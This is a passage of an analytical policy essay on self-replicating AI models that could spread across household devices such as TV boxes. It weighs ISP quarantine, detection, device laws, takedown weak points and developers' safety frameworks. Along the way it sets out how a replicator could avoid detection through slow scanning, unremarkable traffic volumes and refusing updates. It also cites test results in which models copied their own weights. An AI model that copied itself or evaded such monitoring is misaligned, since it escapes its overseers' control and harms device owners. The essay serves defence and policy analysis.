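A rough example can combine the study's percentages with some invented numbers. Suppose again that each copy produces a new one every four days. Suppose also that infections that clear up within 14 days last an average of three days without quarantine and two days with it, and that all others last 60 days.

| Defense | Average life of a copy | Reproduction number |
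|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 days | 4.5 |
| Half of the open devices patched | 17.8 days | 2.2 |
| Every infected household quarantined | 6.6 days | 1.7 |
| Both | 6.6 days | 0.8 |

Patching half of the devices halves the reproduction number because a copy then takes twice as long to find a device it can enter. In this example, neither defense would end the outbreak alone, but both together would.

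The 8 percent of devices that stay infected despite quarantine do most of the spreading, because they account for 4.8 of the 6.6 days. Dealing with those devices would help more than speeding up the cleanup of the rest.

A replicator that split its model across homes would be easier to stop than the table suggests. If each box stayed infected for 60 days on average, a group of 15 running one copy would lose its first box after about four days, and the copy would stop working unless it had a spare. Removing a few boxes could disable a lot of copies.

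However, the example assumes that providers know which households to quarantine. The provider in the study relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines. Those reports covered only about a tenth of the roughly 150 infected addresses that the researchers saw on the provider's network each day by other means. If providers could quarantine only one in ten infected households, the reproduction number in the example would fall only from 4.5 to 4.2.

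Providers also have little reason to quarantine customers. The provider in the study did not quarantine its business customers or those of its cheaper brand. In the slides *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian concludes that quarantine "works but is costly". However, he notes that many of the exploited devices are the providers' own routers, which may give providers more incentive to act.

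### Whether providers would see it

ifanr lists two kinds of traffic that might reveal a replicator to internet providers: gigabytes of weights moving to new devices, and the constant messages between boxes that share a model.

The weights are the easier of the two to spot, but they may stand out less than their total size suggests. If each of 15 boxes sent its part of the model, a little over a gigabyte, to the next group, a household would upload about as much as in an hour-long video call. A provider that sees only the household's total traffic might not find this unusual, even though a TV box has no reason to make video calls.

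The boxes would send each other little data. At 0.39 tokens per second and, say, 5 kilobytes per token, each box would send about 170 megabytes a day, as much as three or four minutes of high-definition video. The pattern of this traffic would be more suspicious than its volume, because a TV box normally gets its films from a few large companies and doesn't exchange messages with boxes in 14 other homes all night.

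Mirai was easier to find because it scanned the internet constantly and its scans had a quirk that identified them. Çetin and colleagues could track it with a darknet, a block of about 300,000 unused internet addresses that should receive no ordinary traffic. A replicator that tried a few targets a day and wrote its own tools might rarely touch a darknet and would have no fixed quirk to look for. To find it, someone would probably first have to examine an infected device and work out what its traffic looked like.

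### Device-security laws

Laws can reduce the number of devices open to attack before an outbreak begins. ifanr mentions bans on default passwords in the UK and elsewhere. These bans work against scripted worms as well as replicators.

Since 29 April 2024, UK rules have prohibited selling connected consumer devices with a shared or easily guessed password. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long they will supply updates, though the law sets no minimum period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

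The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products in a secure default configuration and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Separate EU rules have required basic security in wireless devices since August 2025.

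Measures in the United States are piecemeal. A California law in force since 2020 requires each device either to have a unique password or to make the user set a new one at first use. A federal law from the same year covers devices bought by government agencies. In January 2025 the government launched the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for household products.

A ban on default passwords doesn't protect against a TV box that arrives with malware already installed, as some BadBox 2.0 devices did. Keeping such boxes off the market would help more. British and EU authorities can order unsafe products off sale, but off-brand boxes often come from small sellers on online marketplaces, who can reappear under another name.

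Rules about new products also take years to affect the devices already in people's homes. If TV boxes last six years and every new one were secure, it would take about three years to replace half of the insecure ones. These laws could hardly have made a difference by the end of 2026, but they matter a good deal if replicators are "here to stay", as Zhou and Freeman put it.

A household can replace off-brand TV boxes that no longer get updates and change the factory passwords on its other devices. If its internet provider reports an infection, the household should unplug the infected device, reset it, and update it or change its password as soon as it is back online. A restart alone leaves the device open to the next attack.

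### Is there really nothing to shut off?

Zhou and Freeman say that a replicator has no central off switch. This is true of the model itself, but less clearly true of everything else the replicator might need.

If the replicator downloads its weights instead of carrying them, the download site is a possible weak point, because its operator could remove the file or block suspicious requests. Downloading is easier, since home connections usually download much faster than they upload. But removing a popular model would annoy legitimate users, and other sites would probably still have it. The replicator could also copy the weights from one device to another, which is slower but involves no outside company. It could likewise either download or carry the software that runs the model.

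Updates are another weak point. Mozi, a botnet of household devices, had no central server, and its devices passed instructions to one another. In August 2023 someone sent them an update that shut down most of the botnet. The update had the correct digital signature, so it came from either Mozi's creators or someone who had their key, perhaps the Chinese police. A replicator that accepted no updates would not have this weakness, but its maker could not correct its mistakes, and each copy would have to find its own way around new defenses.

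Splitting a model across several boxes gives a replicator another weakness, because the boxes have to find one another and trust the results they receive. In 2014, an international police operation disrupted GameOver Zeus, a botnet of Windows computers that stole banking details. Its computers kept lists of one another instead of relying on one server, and investigators added false entries that led to machines they controlled. Defenders could similarly add a fake TV box to a group of 15. If that box returned wrong numbers for its two layers, the whole copy would produce nonsense. A replicator small enough to run on one device would be immune to this, though today's models of that size are probably too weak to spread.

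The replicator would always need devices it could reach, so internet providers and manufacturers would have some power over it whatever its design. That power is spread across hundreds of companies in many countries, but a few of them can have a large effect on a particular outbreak. The Satori botnet mostly infected routers in Egypt and Latin America, where people used the vulnerable models. According to eWeek, security researchers worked with the two largest internet providers, and the major attack they had feared did not follow.

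### What happens after a takedown

Stopping a botnet's operators is often easier than cleaning its devices. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency cut off about 30,000 devices in the country from the operators of the first BadBox botnet. The malware stayed on the devices, and within months BadBox 2.0 had infected millions of others worldwide.

Worms can survive for years. Conficker, which infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later, even though Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) analyzed more than four years of darknet data and described Mirai's variants as still among the dominant kinds of malware on household devices.

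In the quarantine study by the Dutch and Japanese team, most infected households were clean within two weeks, yet the overall level of Mirai infections stayed about the same. The worm was infecting new devices as fast as it lost old ones, so its reproduction number was close to one. A modest improvement in cleanup or device security might have made infections decline.

So "here to stay" could mean a replicator on 2 million devices or one that barely survives on a few thousand neglected ones. Conficker does very little now, because a group of companies and researchers registered the web addresses it used to get instructions. A replicator would need no instructions, so even a small surviving population might grow again if a new kind of insecure device became popular.

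*The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* proposes a more aggressive defense, in which people use frontier AI models to break into old devices and protect them. It argues that attackers are too fast for anything else, citing a well-known 2002 paper on how a worm could reach most of the internet's computers in 60 seconds. That argument applies much better to scripted worms than to a replicator that takes weeks to become large.

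Entering other people's devices without permission is also illegal in most countries, and a faulty repair could break them. Governments have used a limited version of this approach. The FBI announced in January 2024 that it had obtained court permission to delete malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked. It also blocked the hackers from getting back in, but only until the owner restarted the router.

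## Whether AI developers' rules cover this danger

AI developers can act earlier than internet providers or device makers, because they decide which models to build and whether to publish their weights. Since 2023 the largest developers have published safety frameworks that set out in advance which model abilities would call for stronger protections.

The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered self-replication. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, a commentary on Palisade's study, is partly right to accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of relaxing those rules while their models were getting better at copying themselves.

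### Anthropic: from trigger to checkpoint to nothing

The first version of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model could reach ASL-3 either by making a catastrophe through misuse much more likely or by showing "autonomous replication in the lab", which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent success rate on a set of test tasks. At ASL-3, the company would have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and it promised to pause training if its protections weren't ready.

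It was not entirely clear which tasks counted. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the appendix should have listed them but instead described tests still to be designed, which would use "simpler precursors" to real replication.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company would then test the model more and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but it would no longer apply those safeguards automatically. Anthropic wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed replication at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3.

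Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. None concerns replication. The misaligned AI threshold comes closest, but it covers sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily, which for now are mostly inside AI companies.

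Anthropic (2026) gave general reasons for the rewrite. Preset levels had proved ambiguous because tests often could not show whether a model had passed one. A single company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

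### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy, which included replication. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, split the category up. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, in which a high enough score requires safeguards before release. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, in which OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop tests and publish summaries where feasible. OpenAI chose this because the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough, and it might make replication a tracked category if that changed.

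Outside readers disagreed about the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that replication belonged at the top level, and noted that RepliBench had come out the same week. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized other parts of the document but said the research categories seemed good.

OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category help explain its decision. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not already cause with the tools of 2021. A replicator on TV boxes would have trouble meeting either condition, since nobody has shown that a household replicator would do anywhere near that much damage, and the Mirai malware dates from 2016. The replicator would more easily meet a third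 condition, that the harm be immediate or impossible to undo.

OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes cases that depend on abilities it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking, so a worm would probably fall under cybersecurity. A model reaches the "high" level in that category if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which would not include a TV box with a factory password. It also reaches that level if it can automate finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice, so a very capable worm might still qualify.

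Google DeepMind (2024) had the most explicit threshold of the three. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself "on hardware it rents". Read literally, this wording would exclude a worm that steals its hardware. Google DeepMind (2025) dropped the level and added new ones for models that can reason well enough about their situation to undermine human control.

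| | First framework | Most recent version described here |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trigger for ASL-3 (2023) | Not among the four thresholds (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Part of a scored category (2023) | Research category, with no safeguards required (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold of its own (2024) | No replication threshold; a level for stealth and awareness of its situation (April 2026) |

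### What the commentator got wrong

Live in the Future is right that Anthropic's thresholds no longer include replication and that OpenAI made it a research matter, but it wrongly places both changes in the twelve months when success in Palisade's tests rose from 6 to 81 percent. Both changes came before the model that scored 6 percent, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025. Anthropic removed the trigger in October 2024, which left only the checkpoint to drop in 2026. DeepMind dropped its threshold in February 2025, and OpenAI made its change that April.

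The companies relaxed these rules while models were still bad at copying themselves. It is fairer to criticize Anthropic for not restoring the trigger once models improved. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect two months after Palisade published its results.

Restoring the 2023 trigger might have changed little in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have met it, which would have required ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had already activated those for its relevant models in May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons. The public would have been clearly informed that a model could replicate, but security would probably not have improved much.

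### Rules for the wrong models

Even the 2023 trigger would not have applied to the models in the October warning, because Anthropic's policy covers only its own models. The open-weight models in Anthropic's experiments came from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Z.ai.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. The list includes Google DeepMind and Meta but not Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was one of sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one.

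A published policy may not cover small models either. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models as those whose general abilities are close to or above those of Google's other models. Gemma 4 26B is far weaker than Google's best models. The company may check models outside this definition but does not promise to. OpenAI's framework covers smaller versions of its models if they show an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Otherwise, they ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

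This makes sense for most of the dangers the frameworks address. A small model usually contains less information about biological weapons than a large one, so testing a company's best model covers the worst case. Replication on household devices is different, because the dangerous model would be the first one able to copy itself that is also small enough to run on them, and it might be a year behind the most advanced models when it appears.

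The protections are also poorly suited to this danger. Storing weights securely is useless once a company has published them, and DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove a model's built-in safeguards.

DeepMind's framework still allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also lets the company count a release as adding little risk if a rival's equally capable model is already available with few safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, but promises to announce any use of it and to stay more protective than the rival. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out this kind of reasoning about other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

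The reasoning is sound for each release taken separately, because someone building a replicator needs only one suitable model and a second adds little. But it puts nearly all the responsibility on whichever company publishes the first suitable model, and that company may have no framework.

### What the law covers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Companies decide much of what goes into these frameworks, so the rules do not by themselves make a company reinstate a threshold it has dropped.

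SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, though the law does not mention self-replication by name. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar language for what it calls loss of control, which includes being unable to shut a model down.

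Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that the most capable systems might pose, contrary to Live in the Future's claim that the act does not specifically address self-replication. A recital only explains a law and creates no duty. The code of practice goes a little further by naming the ability to self-replicate among the things that developers should consider when they assess risks.

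In its September 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, a Chinese national standards committee mentioned self-replication as part of a possible future loss of control. The framework is official guidance, not law, but it matters because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

Small models escape most of these rules because of how little computing power it takes to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that works out as:

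6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

That is a little over half the EU's threshold and about 6 percent of California's. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold, but it would first need a reason to examine the model.

The American bills of late 2026 also concentrate on frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. None had become law by early December. If the bills define the models they regulate by size or training cost, they would probably not cover a 27-billion-parameter model.

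The law is much clearer about people who release worms. Releasing one is already a crime in most countries, whether or not it contains an AI model. An American jury convicted Robert Morris for releasing a worm in 1988, under a law that is still in force.

### The dispute over open weights

If the rules for frontier models don't cover small ones, the remaining option is to act before a small model's weights become public. People disagree about whether the benefits of doing so would outweigh the drawbacks.

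Those in favor argue that because nobody can recall published weights, the developer has one chance to test the model and should test it in the form an attacker would use. OpenAI's framework calls for this, including extra training to bring out dangerous abilities if the weights will be released. Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that this version still fell short of the "high" level. It released a 20-billion-parameter model at the same time. Replication was not a tracked category, so the framework did not require OpenAI to test for it.

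A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with material on biological weapons, using models of about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

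Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried filtering on a leading model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and published the weights of in November. The Next Web reported the effect in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026):

| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
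| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The filtered model failed 19 percent of the time, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent. But filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of a model's hacking skill seems to come from its programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

Filtering would probably do even less against replication. Installing a model on a new machine is ordinary technical work, and filtering out that knowledge would ruin the model for many legitimate users. A worm's creators could also supply the missing information, as the University of Toronto team did with published reports of new security flaws.

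Supporters of open weights reply that restrictions would hurt defenders and fail to stop attackers. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Z.ai's founder argued more broadly that AI should not be a privilege of the few. In a statement copied into the discussion thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, the founder also complained that access to some frontier models had been "abruptly cut off for non-technical reasons". A router manufacturer has a practical reason to agree, because it can search its software for flaws by running an open model on its own computers, without sending its code to another company or worrying that the service will disappear.

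Research on replication also depends on open models. Without published weights, Palisade could not have tested whether a model copies its own weights, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's results.

They also argue that restrictions would not bind everyone. Developers in several countries publish small models, and a country that banned the practice would mostly push users toward foreign models. A new rule also would not affect models that are already public, such as the one that completed Palisade's four-country chain.

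That is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but a weaker one against testing. Training a competitive small model is expensive, and only a handful of companies do it well. If Alibaba, Google and a few others ran a copying test before each release, they would cover most of the models that someone building a replicator would want to use. The test would cost them little, since Anthropic's version needed only eight rented machines. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-9B, which could not complete the copying task in Anthropic's test, could still have been released unchanged.

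The companies would still have to decide what to do when a small model passed the test. If they withheld it, they would lose users and might only delay the problem until a competitor released something similar. Even a delay of two or three months would be useful if they explained the reason to device makers and internet providers, who could use the time to fix the most vulnerable devices and learn what the program's traffic looks like. A company that published the model anyway could at least publish the test result with it.
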